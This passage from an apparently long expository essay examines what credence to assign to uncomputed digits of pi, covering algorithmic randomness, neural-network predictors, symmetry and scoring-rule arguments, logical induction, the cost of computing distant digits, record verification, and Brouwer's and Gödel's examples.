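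Razeto and Rossi also note that the digits of π are not random in the algorithmic sense. This is true because a program can print them. Razeto and Rossi's reason is that the definition of π determines its digits, which isn't sufficient. Gregory Chaitin defined a number as the probability that a program with randomly chosen bits will eventually halt. Once we fix the programming language, this definition determines every digit, yet the number is Martin-Löf random.

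Almost every real number is Martin-Löf random, and every Martin-Löf random number is normal. No computable number is Martin-Löf random, so π, 1/7 and Champernowne's number are all non-random by this definition. The definition therefore can't explain why someone should be nearly certain about the googolth digit of 1/7 or Champernowne's number but not about π's.

### Digits without a label

The gamblers that win by betting on the digits of π all have a program for computing π built in. An observer who sees a string of digits without knowing its source has to find the rule first.

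An observer who sees enough of an algebraic number's initial bits can compute the later ones. In *Polynomial factorization and nonrandomness of bits of algebraic and some transcendental numbers*, Kannan, Lenstra and Lovász (1988) showed how to use the initial bits to recover the number's minimal polynomial (the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has the number as a root). The observer can then compute all the later bits from the polynomial and enough initial bits to identify the right root. Both steps take polynomial time.

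Suppose a number begins 0.6180339887. Its square is about 0.3819660112, and the two add up to 0.9999999999, so the number nearly satisfies x² + x = 1. Ten arbitrary digits would hardly come so close to solving such a simple equation by chance, so the number is probably an exact solution. The positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, and its next ten digits are 4989484820.

In general, the observer looks for whole numbers a₀, a₁, ..., a_d, not too large and not all 0, that make a₀ + a₁x + ... + a_d x^d very close to 0. Trying every combination would take exponential time. Lattice reduction finds suitable coefficients much faster, much as PSLQ found the BBP formula. The number of bits the observer needs depends on the degree d and the size of the coefficients.

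This rules out using the bits of a secretly chosen algebraic number as a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, because nobody without the secret should be able to predict such a generator's next bit. It also shows that a number can look random when we count blocks of its digits but not when we search for an equation it satisfies. Plouffe found no pattern in a billion digits of √2, and the number may well be normal, but an observer who has never heard of √2 could identify it from its first ten digits.

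Kannan and colleagues extended their method to some transcendental numbers. π is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients, but its cosine is −1. Someone given π's digits without being told the number would soon notice this by trying a few standard functions.

But it matters where the digits start. If we drop the first m decimals of √2, the rest is still an algebraic number, but its equation has coefficients of about m digits, so the observer needs a string at least roughly that long. A hundred digits from around the quadrillionth place would not be enough. An observer with thirty consecutive digits of π could search the published files. If the digits came from the first 314 trillion, they would almost certainly match in only one place, and the observer could read off the next digit. No known method would help with digits from further out.

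### Machine-learning models

Some researchers have tried to predict the digits of π with a learned model instead of a formula. The published work uses two symbols, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. No sound study appears to report how often such a model correctly predicts the next decimal digit, for which random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

In *Learning from Pseudo-Randomness with an Artificial Neural Network*, Fan and Wang (2018) replaced each decimal of π with a 0 or a 1, depending on whether it was below 5. They trained a small neural network to predict each symbol from the previous six and claimed that it beat chance by five standard deviations, based on its 51.28% success rate on the 40,000 training examples. But a table listing the more common next symbol for each of the 64 six-symbol patterns would score about 51.6% on 40,000 examples from a fair coin,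 because it would fit chance patterns in that sample.

The success rates on later digits were 50.12% over 900,000 examples and, after retraining, 50.03% over nine million. These rates are 2.2 and 1.7 standard deviations above one half, which is weak evidence for a real effect. Razeto and Rossi's much larger counts of seven-digit blocks are evidence against it. If the seventh digit depended on the previous six even as weakly as the lower rate suggests, each of their 628 chi-square totals should have been about five standard deviations too high, but the p-values were spread evenly.

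In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) report a more careful experiment. They trained a 300-million-parameter model only on artificial sequences, each from a newly generated random process, so it had to infer the rule behind a sequence from the sequence itself. They then gave it real sequences without further training and measured its loss in bits per symbol. The loss is 1 for a predictor that always gives both symbols probability one half, and close to 0 for one that nearly always gives the correct symbol a probability close to 1.

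| Binary sequence | Cost per symbol after a million symbols |
|---|---|
| Rudin–Shapiro sequence, a simple function of the binary digits of each position | 0.04 |
| Kolakoski sequence, which lists the lengths of its own runs | 0.13 |
| 1 at each prime position and 0 elsewhere | 0.28 |
| Binary digits of π | 1.00 |

A predictor based only on how the primes thin out would have a loss of 0.37 on them, so the model had learned some further structure. On π it did no better than a coin toss, but a loss that rounds to 1.00 is a fairly coarse result, since it allows a success rate of up to about 54%. Counts of digit blocks put much tighter limits on any dependence between nearby digits.

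Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich explain the model's failure by saying that nothing in a prefix reveals the rule for π. This is too strong if applied to every observer, because someone who searches through well-known constants and functions can identify π from its first few dozen bits. The model had a million bits, but it had learned to detect rules that resemble its training sequences, and the known ways of computing π look nothing like them.

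### Unpredictable for whom, and where

Whether the digits of π are predictable depends on the predictor's computing resources and on which positions it has to predict. In the table, the predictor knows the number is π and, except in the first row, receives only the position n.

| Budget | Decimal digits of π within reach |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of states, reading the digits in order | Any finite list built in beforehand; if π is normal, no unlimited winnings |
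| Memory of order log n, with no time limit | All |
| Time up to a fixed power of n | All |
| Time up to a fixed power of the length of n | No known method reaches them all |
| One large server and a few months in 2025 | The first 314 trillion |

Nobody has proved that the fourth budget is too small, so calling the googolth digit unpredictable means that no one has a way to find it with the resources available. Whether a digit is unpredictable in this sense depends on the base as well as the budget. With the resources of Takahashi's supercomputer run, one can find the hexadecimal digit at position 10^17 but not the decimal digit there.

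## What could single out one tenth

If someone can't rule out any of the ten digits, any ten credences that add up to 1 will protect them from a sure loss. We therefore need a further premise to defend a credence of one tenth in each possible value of the googolth digit of π. That premise could be about the symmetry of the ten possibilities, the digits already computed, the accuracy of forecasts, or the money a trader could make from badly chosen prices.

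### Symmetry

According to the principle of indifference, someone who has no more reason to expect one possibility than another should give them equal credence. There are ten possible digits, so each gets 0.1. This argument needs no counting or computing, so a person who knew π only as 3.14 could use it.

The argument's weak point is the premise that the reasoner has no reason to favor any digit, because the ten digits play different roles in arithmetic. A perfect square never ends in 7, and a prime above 5 always ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The googolth digit of π is also the last digit of a particular whole number, and if that number were a square, the digit could not be 7. Nobody knows a fact like this about the number, but the premise is about what the reasoner knows, and a little work can make it false. Someone who has never divided 1 by 7 might give a credence of one tenth to a distant digit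 of 1/7 being 0, although the expansion has no 0s after the decimal point.

Symmetry also gives different answers under different descriptions. If the possibilities are "a 7" and "not a 7", each gets one half. If they are "prime", "composite" and "neither", each gets one third, and splitting each third equally among its digits gives 1/12 to 7 and 1/6 to 0. The ten claims "it is a 0", "it is a 1" and so on differ only in the numeral, while "not a 7" combines nine of them. That is a good reason to start from the ten digits, but it relies on a judgment about which descriptions are natural, and the principle of indifference doesn't supply one.

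A further choice matters more when a person has seen some digits. She could treat all strings of digits as equally likely. Her credence that the next digit is a 7 would then be one tenth whatever came before, even after 314 trillion 7s in a row. Or she could treat every possible set of ten totals as equally likely, and all strings with the same totals as equally likely. After N digits that include m 7s, her credence in another 7 would then be

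(m + 1)/(N + 10).

With the record count of 7s in π, this probability is almost equal to their observed share. After an unbroken run of 7s, it would be almost 1. Both methods treat the ten digits alike, but only the method based on totals lets her learn from the digits she has seen.

### Observed frequency

The formula above turns a count into a credence, and most people who cite the computed digits of π have something like it in mind. Using it means assuming that a digit's position doesn't matter, so that the counted digits are as good evidence about the googolth digit as about the next one.

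This is easy to accept for the first digit after the record but harder for the googolth. The 314 trillion known decimals make up about 3 parts in 10^86 of the first googol, and they all come from the beginning, so they are not a random sample. The counts can also mislead when the frequencies drift, as the share of 0s does in Champernowne's number.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the rate at which similar claims are true, but their rule also leaves open which claims are similar. The googolth position is a power of ten. Only fifteen such positions (1, 10, 100 and so on up to 10^14) lie within the record, too few to learn anything from. If we count all positions instead, we assume that being a power of ten makes no difference. That seems right, since there is no known connection between π and powers of ten that would favor a digit there, but it is another judgment of symmetry, between positions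 instead of digits.

### Accuracy

Forecasters often score a prediction by its logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the credence given to what turned out to be true. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. If someone uses the same ten credences, one for each digit, at every position of a sequence in which each digit has frequency one tenth, her average loss is smallest when every credence is 0.1.

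| Credences | Loss if the digit is a 7 | Loss if it is not | Average loss if each digit has frequency one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on each digit | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 0.19 on 7, 0.09 on each other digit | 1.661 | 2.408 | 2.333 |
| 0.91 on 7, 0.01 on each other digit | 0.094 | 4.605 | 4.154 |

The small gap between 2.303 and 2.333 accumulates over many digits. Eight of the first hundred decimals of π are 7s, and the even credences give that string a probability about 95 times as high as the credences in the second row do. The second row would do better only if more than 14.1% of the digits were 7s.

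This argument assumes what we wanted to justify. One tenth has the lowest average loss because we calculated the average using a frequency of one tenth. If the frequency of 7s were 0.12, the best credence in a 7 would be 0.12. For a single digit, there is no average to minimize. If the googolth digit is a 7, the person whose credence in a 7 was 0.91 has the best score in the table.

Another version of the argument uses the worst case instead of an assumption about frequency. Assigning 0.1 to every digit gives a loss of 2.303 whatever the digit is. Any other ten credences that add up to 1 include one below 0.1, so they risk a larger loss. One tenth is the safest choice, even for a single digit. But this argument applies only to someone who cares more about the worst case than about expected loss, and the answer still depends on how the possibilities are described. If we score only "it is a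 7" against "it is not", the safest credence is one half.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues start from betting instead. They imagine a reasoner who posts a price every day for every sentence in a formal language and has to buy or sell at that price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a credence. Their criterion uses the following definitions:

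- A deductive process is a computable procedure that adds sentences to a list of proved ones each day. In their standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a rule that chooses what to buy and sell each day. It is efficient if it needs at most a fixed power of n steps on day n. Its orders can depend on prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't make an order jump.
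- A plausible world is an assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that the sentences proved so far do not rule out by the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- A trader exploits the market if its net worth, measured on every day and in every world plausible on that day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

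Suppose the market keeps offering sets of ten tickets on digits of π at 8 cents a ticket. Once the deductive process has proved that exactly one of a set's ten claims is true, the set costs 80 cents but is worth $1 in every plausible world, even if nobody has computed the digit. The trader would exploit the market by repeatedly buying such sets with limited stakes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of the ten prices must approach $1 over such a series of sets. This rules out charging 50 cents a ticket forever, but it doesn't require each ticket's price to approach 10 cents.

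They also prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into one "trading firm", giving less money to those further down the list, and then looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. In a comment on Yuan's article, Oscar Cunningham explains that the continuity rule guarantees such prices exist, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Without that rule, no price would be safe for a sentence like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", since traders could buy it whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise.

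A logical inductor's prices are coherent only in the limit of infinitely many days. We can't improve on this by computing fully coherent credences at the start. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines several natural ways of assigning probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic. Some can't be defined in the language of arithmetic, because defining them would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved can't be done in that language. The most natural weaker version can be defined but can't be computed.

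### The theorem and its example from π

The relevant result for one tenth is a theorem about learning pseudorandom frequencies. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be sentences that the axioms each prove or refute, and suppose a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. If the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of φₙ on day n tends to p as n grows.

"Pseudorandom" has an exact meaning here. A weighting gives each sentence a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. The theorem considers every weighting that an efficient program can specify, including those that depend continuously on the market's own prices up to day n. For each of these weightings, the fraction

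(total weight of the true sentences among the first n) / (total weight of the first n sentences)

must converge to p. If all the weights are 1, this fraction is the ordinary frequency of true sentences. If they are 0s and 1s, it is the frequency in a selected subsequence. So the condition requires that no efficient rule can select a subsequence with a larger or smaller share of true sentences. Normality is a similar condition with much weaker rules, those of finite-state gamblers.

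The theorem doesn't give 10% when φₙ is "the nth digit of π is a 7", because an efficient trader has enough time on day n to compute the first n digits of π. The trader can therefore write down the true claim about the nth digit, and another of the paper's theorems implies that the price of that claim on day n tends to $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead let φₙ be the claim that the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which is easy to define but grows extraordinarily fast. On its usual definition, the first four positions are 3, 7, 61 and

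2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3.

A program can write down each sentence quickly because the sentence only has to define the digit's position, not calculate it. But nobody could compute the digit in the fourth sentence, since its position is far beyond a googol.

The sequence of positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, whose hundredth term is a googol, may not grow fast enough. No known method finds the digit at position 10^n in a number of steps bounded by a power of n, but weightings can use the market's prices, and the theory sets no limit on how long the market takes to calculate them. If the market spent more than 10^n steps on day n, its prices might reflect the digit at position 10^n, and a weighting could then use them to pick out the 7s. Ackermann positions grow so fast that they exceed almost any running time the market might have.

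If no permitted weighting can predict the digits at these positions, and a tenth of them are 7s, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 10 cents. The price of each individual claim still goes to $0 or $1 after the deductive process settles it.

This assumption is different from the normality of π. The Ackermann positions are so sparse that we could change every digit there to a 7 without affecting any limiting frequency in the whole expansion. So π could be normal even if the right price for these claims were close to $1, and it could fail to be normal even if the right price were 10 cents.

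Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a case where the frequency of true claims may never settle. Their sequence has one claim that the first Ackermann digit is even, then ten that the second is, a hundred that the third is, a thousand that the fourth is, and so on. The first three digits are 1, 6 and 5, so 10 of the first 111 claims are true. After the next thousand, the share will be 91% if the fourth digit is even and 1% if it is odd. A person who can't predict these digits should still give each new claim a credence of about one half. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case by using only weightings that put a limited total weight on the claims between any day n and some later day, so that no single block of copies can dominate the average.

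### A trader that sells at 15 cents

Suppose the digits at the Ackermann positions are pseudorandom with frequency one tenth, but the market infinitely often prices "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents or more. A trader sells one share each time, and owes $1 if the digit is a 7. After 100 sales at 15 cents, it has received $15 and should owe about $10, because about ten of the digits will be 7s. It makes about 5 cents a share without predicting any digit.

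This simple trader doesn't yet exploit the market, because it may have to wait a very long time for each digit. If it kept selling in the meantime, there would be plausible worlds in which all the unsettled digits were 7s, and its losses in those worlds would have no limit. It would also break the continuity rule if it sold a full share at 15 cents and nothing at 14.99. The trader in the proof avoids both problems. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the case where the market's price is too low, and the trader for a price that is too high works the same way in reverse:

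1. It sells nothing at 12.5 cents or less, its full amount at 15 cents or more, and a proportionate amount in between.
2. It never has more than one share's worth of sales on unsettled claims. If it has sold 0.6 of a share on such claims, its full amount is 0.4.
3. Each day it spends a limited time checking which of its earlier claims the deductive process has settled. If it is not sure, it treats the claim as unsettled.

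Every claim is settled eventually, so the trader always becomes free to sell again, and the price keeps returning to 15 cents. The amounts the trader sells each day therefore add up to infinity. They also lie between 0 and 1 and depend continuously on the prices, so they are a permitted weighting.

The pseudorandomness condition implies that one tenth of the shares the trader sells will pay out in the long run. The trader receives at least 12.5 cents for each share and pays out an average of 10 cents, so its profit from settled claims grows without limit, while unsettled claims can cost it at most $1. The trader therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor. So a logical inductor can price φₙ at 15 cents or more on day n only finitely many times. The same argument works for 11 cents or 10.1 cents, and a trader that buys instead of selling rules out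 prices that stay too low.

The one tenth in this argument comes from the assumed frequency. If 12% of the Ackermann digits were 7s in every permitted selection, the same proof would show the price approaching 12 cents. The theorem shows that a reasoner who avoids exploitation will learn such a frequency, but we still have to explain why we expect it to be one tenth.

### What the theorem leaves open

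The theorem doesn't fix a credence for any single digit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one however we change its prices on finitely many days. The deductive process will settle the googolth digit on some finite day, so a market could price "the googolth digit is a 7" at 99 cents every day until then and still meet the criterion. This is possible because the criterion rules out only unlimited profit at limited risk, which no trader can make from one digit. The paper's example also skips the googolth position, going from position 61 to one far beyond a googol.

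The theorem also doesn't give a day by which the price gets close to 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related limit on any logical inductor. No program can compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. With such a program, we could test any sentence by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin at which the price was still too low after the computed day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem never converges to $1. This would give us a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists.

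That result covers all sentences at once, so it doesn't rule out a useful bound for claims about digits alone. But in the π example, with the standard deductive process and known methods, the trader that sells a share on day 4 has to wait something like 2^(2^(2^65536)) days to find out whether it owes a dollar. Before then, only three claims in the sequence have been settled, all of them false, and three digits are hardly enough evidence that the frequency is one tenth.

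The third gap is that nobody has proved that the Ackermann digits of π are pseudorandom in the required sense, or even that the share of 7s among them converges. Garrabrant and colleagues state this as an assumption. It is hard to see how anyone could test it, because we can compute only three digits of the sequence. We still expect one tenth because each digit appears about equally often among nearby digits, and because there is no known reason why a particular digit should be favored at these positions.

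A weaker guarantee holds without this assumption. For any efficiently written sequence of claims that the axioms settle, the gap between the average price of φₙ on day n and the share of claims that are true comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If the gap converges, it converges to 0. So the market can't stay at 15 cents forever on a sequence in which a tenth of the claims are true. This guarantee too applies only in the long run, and to averages rather than individual claims.

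### Replies and later work

Critics have concentrated on the missing time limits. In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a LessWrong discussion, Rob argues that the criterion addresses whether a trader can make an infinite profit but not how soon the market corrects the mistake that the trader exploits. On any given day, the algorithm has considered only finitely many traders, and the one we care about may not be among them. If somebody secretly changed the program to stop adding traders after some enormous number, all the paper's guarantees would fail, yet nobody would see a different price in their lifetime. Rob compares this with looking for the root of an equation by trying all fractions in an arbitrary order, which will eventually get as close as we like, though that alone is no reason to use the method.

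His main opponent in the discussion, Vadim, replies that ordinary Bayesian learning has the same limitation. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until a very late date, no method can tell them apart before then, and a hypothesis with a low initial probability takes longer to become the most probable. He also points out that combining traders gives a stronger result than the criterion does, because it limits the number of mistakes, though not when they happen.

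We can work out such a limit from the algorithm in *Logical Induction*. Its trading firm gives a weight of 1/2^(k+b) to the kth trader on its list when that trader has a budget of b dollars. The market's prices keep the firm's total profit to at most $1, and the other traders can lose the firm at most $2, so this trader can make at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $10, that is about 4 × 10^33 dollars. At a profit of 5 cents a sale, the trader could make about 8 × 10^34 sales at 15 cents before the mispricing has to stop. The algorithm might learn much faster than this, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

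Vadim suggests listing the traders by program length, so that short, simple strategies such as "sell if the price is well above 10 cents" get more weight. Rob agrees that results for a good ordering would be interesting, and thinks they would tell us more about practical value than the criterion does. I. J. Good's point about the effort that thinking takes also applies, because the algorithm can't direct its effort toward a particular question, so someone who wants a price for the googolth digit has to wait while it prices everything else.

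David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, commented on Yuan's article that mathematicians' confidence in unproved claims often comes from analogy, and that the paper had little to offer about it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a logical inductor will learn from any analogy that an efficient program can express as two sequences of claims that are usually true or false together. Our own reasoning about the googolth digit is partly an analogy with the computed digits. But knowing that the trillionth digit is a 2 doesn't help us predict the digit at any Ackermann position. At most, each digit occurs with the same frequency among the computed digits as among those at Ackermann positions, so Benson-Tilsen's answer doesn't cover the step from one group to the other.

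Garrabrant and colleagues never intended the algorithm for practical use. They suggested that someone might build a practical version for a narrow domain, using very fast traders and an approximate search for prices, but did not test this idea. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) still described the theory as lacking effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the criterion in essentially its 2016 form. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a practical logical inductor or a convergence bound that would be useful for digits of π.

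Logical induction has alternatives. Members of the same group had earlier required only that a program's answers converge to the right frequency along a sequence of ever harder questions, as in the Benford test. The theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators is another alternative. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) deals with choices instead of credences. An agent faces a long series of decisions and has a set of hypotheses, which recommend choices and come with promised rewards. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose promised rewards materialize. Someone offered tickets on digits of π would then ask which tickets to buy instead of what to believe. But the standard again applies to a series of decisions, so it can't settle what to do about a single ticket.

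*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) discusses heuristic estimators, which would estimate a quantity from arguments about it, even arguments that fall short of proof. A logical inductor relies instead on methods that have done well so far. The work builds on a proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues that we should presume two quantities are independent until someone gives an argument that they are not. Applied to π, this kind of presumption could support one tenth for the googolth digit directly, without a sequence of similar bets. It would be a more careful form of the argument from symmetry, in which the reasoner has to revise her credence when she finds an argument that favors a particular digit. Researchers have not yet agreed on a formal account of which arguments should count and how much each should change the estimate.

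## Credences for particular claims about digits

A credence of one tenth suits someone who has to bet on a digit of π without finding out what it is. If she could compute the digit, she has to decide whether the bet is worth the effort. Suppose somebody offers her a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if a certain digit is a 7. If she buys it without computing the digit, her expected profit is 0. If she computes the digit first, she buys only if it is a 7, which has probability 0.1 by her present credence, and she then makes $90. Computing the digit is therefore worth $9 to her in advance, or 9% of the payout. If we subtract the cost of thinking, as I. J. Good recommended, she should compute the digit only when that costs less than $9.

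StorageReview priced the electricity for its 314 trillion digits at $517 to $861, assuming 12 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table scales this cost in proportion to the number of digits, which slightly underestimates it for more distant digits.

| Position of the digit | Cost of electricity | Payout that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | Under a thousandth of a cent | Under a cent |
| 10^15 | $1,600 to $2,700 | $18,000 to $30,000 |
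| 10^100 | About $2 × 10^88 | About $2 × 10^89 |

At the millionth place, her time costs more than the electricity. If she values it at $20 an hour and takes half a minute to look up the digit, she should do so for any payout above about $2. At the quadrillionth place, she would also need a server for about a year and over a hundred 61-terabyte drives as working space, where StorageReview used 34. If the bet has to be settled within six months, the computation won't help her at any price.

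The last row understates the difficulty of computing the googolth digit. The computation would use about 5 × 10^95 joules, but converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into energy would yield only about 10^70 joules. No payout could justify the attempt, so she should bet according to her credence of one tenth.

People have been wrong before about which digits are out of reach. *Particularities of PI* (2009), a repost of a text by Jonathan Borwein, recounts that someone asked Daniel Shanks in the 1960s what mankind would never determine about π. Shanks, who had recently helped compute 100,000 digits, answered "the billionth". The Chudnovsky brothers passed that digit in 1989. Fast multiplication had cut the work for n digits from roughly n² steps to little more than n, but even n steps are far too many for the googolth digit.

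### After the computation

Once she has computed a digit, her credence in the result should be close to 1 but not equal to it. Rounding can change a digit, as it did when Sze's program gave 6F instead of 70. Hardware and software can also fail. *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* lists five interruptions from disk errors and a bug that had to be fixed before the run could continue. Numberworld's *News (2025)* reports that preparations for the 300-trillion-digit record exposed another bug in the same program, which StorageReview had not run into because its machine was too small.

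A second computation helps most if it would not repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose each of two programs gives the right digit 99% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine. If one program prints a 2, her credence in the 2 should be 0.99. If both print a 2 and their errors are independent, the chance that they are wrong is

(0.01²/9) / (0.99² + 0.01²/9),

or about 1 in 88,000. But suppose there is also one chance in a thousand that a shared fault makes both programs print the same wrong digit. The chance of error is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the shared fault. Running the same programs again would barely reduce it.

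This is why *Records Set by y-cruncher* requires two "computationally independent" methods for a record. If two programs for √π compute π in different ways but use the same square-root routine, a bug in that routine would give the same wrong digits both times. William Shanks's decimals of π were wrong from the 528th on, but nobody noticed until the 1940s, when D. F. Ferguson computed π from a different formula and got different digits.

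The main run for the 300-trillion-digit record of π took 225 days. A 6.14-hour BBP check of its last hexadecimal digits replaced a second full computation. This check can catch earlier errors because the main program includes a step designed to make them show up in the last digits. It doesn't cover the conversion to decimal, so the program verifies that separately. In 2019 Emma Haruka Iwao's team also compared samples of its decimals with Trueb's and found no discrepancies, according to Numberworld's *Google Cloud Topples the Pi Record*. Only StorageReview has announced decimals beyond the 300 trillionth place, so they can't yet be compared this way, and a reader should be slightly less sure of them than of the trillionth.

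### Brouwer's block

Claims about where a pattern occurs can deserve very different credences from claims about whether it occurs at all. The mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer founded intuitionism, which allows mathematicians to assert "A or B" only if they can prove A or prove B. Fletcher (2020), in *Brouwer’s Weak Counterexamples and the Creative Subject*, explains that Brouwer's first examples concerned the block 0123456789 in the decimals of π. Anyone can check whether the block starts at a given position, but at the time nobody could prove either that it occurred somewhere or that it never did.

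Brouwer used the open question to define a number x. If the block first occurs at position n, x is (−1/2)^n, and if it never occurs, x is 0. We can calculate x as precisely as we like, because if the block does not start at any of the first n positions, x is less than 1/2^n away from 0. But to say whether x was positive, negative or zero, Brouwer would have had to settle whether the block occurs. He concluded that an intuitionist could not assert that every real number is positive, negative or zero.

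In 1997 Yasumasa Kanada and Daisuke Takahashi found the block at position 17,387,594,880. That position is even, so Brouwer's x is positive. His argument still works because, as Fletcher points out, an intuitionist can always switch to another unsettled question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Luitzen Egbertus Jan Brouwer* uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes.

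Before 1997, someone could reasonably have set their credence by treating the digits as rolls of a fair ten-sided die. The block then starts at any given position with probability 1/10^10. The chance that it starts at none of the first N positions is about (1 − 1/10^10)^N, so the chance of at least one occurrence is about 1 − exp(−N/10^10).

| Positions searched | Chance of at least one 0123456789 |
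|---|---|
| 707, the most anyone had published in Brouwer's youth | 0.00000007 |
| One million | 0.0001 |
| One billion | 0.095 |
| 17,387,594,880 | 0.82 |
| 100 billion | 0.99995 |

A reader of Brouwer could reasonably have been almost certain that the block was not in the first million decimals and almost certain that it occurred somewhere. *Particularities of PI* says that finding the first occurrence of any ten-digit block seemed "well-nigh impossible" at the time, but that judgment was about the limits of computers. Brouwer could have accepted both credences, because he was asking what mathematicians could prove, and even a credence of 0.99995 is not a proof.

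The block first appeared later than the expected wait of about ten billion places, but the next occurrences came faster. Hudson's *A101815*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists six positions, the last at 43,289,964,000. Random digits would produce an average of 4.3 occurrences by that point, and at least six about 27% of the time.

The formula needs a correction for blocks that can overlap themselves. *Intuitionists need new examples* (2005) mentions that ten 7s in a row occur at position 22,869,046,249. If the digit after such a block is also a 7, another block starts one place later, so these blocks tend to come in clusters. The expected number of blocks is the same as for 0123456789, but the expected number of clusters is only nine tenths as large. The chance of finding ten 7s in a row by that position was therefore about 0.87, not the 0.90 that the formula gives.

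An article in The Conversation argues against assigning probabilities to fixed digits, since the second decimal of π, for example, is always 4 and we can't ask how likely another digit is to be there. Yet it also gives a 0.08% chance of six 9s in a row appearing as early as they do in π, at around the 760th place. Those 9s are as fixed as the 4, so the 0.08% makes sense only as a credence for someone who has not seen the digits. It also applies only if that person chose six 9s in advance, because six of any other digit would have been just as striking. The chance of six identical digits in a row by that point is about 0.7%.

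### Gödel's generalisation

In a 1951 lecture, Kurt Gödel gave an example of a claim about all whole numbers that evidence could make probable. The claim, which MacFie quotes, is that for each n there is at least one digit other than 0 between the nth and the n²th decimals of π. Gödel said the claim's probability approaches 1 as we verify it for larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos wondered whether it makes sense to ask what that probability is, or at which n it passes 0.999.

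If we treat the digits as die rolls, we can answer Boolos. There are n² − n − 1 digits between the two positions. For n = 10 this is 89, so the chance that they are all 0s is 10^(−89). For n = 11 it is 10^(−109), and for n = 12 it is 10^(−131). The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even though the stretches overlap. So the chance of a failure at any n from 10 up is at most just over 10^(−89). If we start at n = 3 instead, it is about 0.00001. For n = 2 the only digit in between is the third decimal, which is a 1. Checking that one digit takes the probability of no failure past 0.999.

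The claim holds for every n up to about 314 trillion, because for each of these there is a later published digit that is not 0. For the claim to fail at the next n, all of the about 10^29 digits in its stretch would have to be 0s.

A reasoner should not use such tiny probabilities as her credence that the claim is false, because they are calculated on the assumption that the digits behave like die rolls. Suppose she assigns a probability of one in a billion to some unknown fact about π that produces enormous runs of 0s. That possibility is far more likely than a chance failure at n = 10, so she can still be nearly certain of the claim, but at odds of about a billion to one instead of 10^89 to one.

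For Gödel's own example, she doesn't have to rely on this reasoning, because a theorem published two years after his lecture settles it. In 1953 Kurt Mahler proved that no fraction p/q with q at least 2 lies within 1/q^42 of π. The rest takes three steps:

1. Suppose all the digits between the nth and the n²th are 0s. Cutting π off after n places then gives a fraction with denominator 10^n that lies within 1/10^(n²−1) of π.
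2. By Mahler's theorem, the distance must be more than 1/10^(42n). So n² − 1 is less than 42n, which is impossible if n is 43 or more.
3. For n from 2 to 42, we can look at the digits. The first 43 decimals of π contain a single 0, at position 32, so one of the next two digits after the nth is always different from 0. For n = 2, where only one digit lies in between, that digit is the 1 we have already checked.

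The claim has no known proof if we ask for a 7 instead of any digit other than 0. There is a 7 between the nth and the n²th decimals for every n from 4 up to about 314 trillion. For the next n, the chance that random digits in that range contain no 7 is about 10^(−4.5 × 10^27). But nobody has proved even that π contains infinitely many 7s. Near-certainty seems justified here too, but it depends on the credence that 7s keep appearing, which we can't calculate by assuming the digits are random.

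Successful checks alone would not justify it. For example, the claim that π never has twenty 0s in a row would, for random digits, hold through the first 314 trillion places with a probability of about 0.999997, but eventually fail with probability 1. So someone who expects π to behave like random digits should be almost certain that this claim is false, however many digits pass the test. The claim about 7s is different because the stretches grow so fast that the chances of failure add up to a very small number. MacFie cites Gottlob Frege's complaint that numbers lack the uniformity that makes induction reliable in other fields, and these two claims illustrate it.

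MacFie also raises two difficulties for assigning objective credences to such claims. First, a claim may have neither a proof nor a refutation, and then a bet on it never pays out. If the claim about the 7s is false, a counterexample would settle the bet if anyone could compute that far, but if the claim is true, there may be no proof. Second, for a single claim that can be proved or refuted, the best possible method is one with the right answer built in. MacFie therefore thinks we should evaluate general methods of assigning credences, applied to many claims, instead of individual credences.

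### Linked claims

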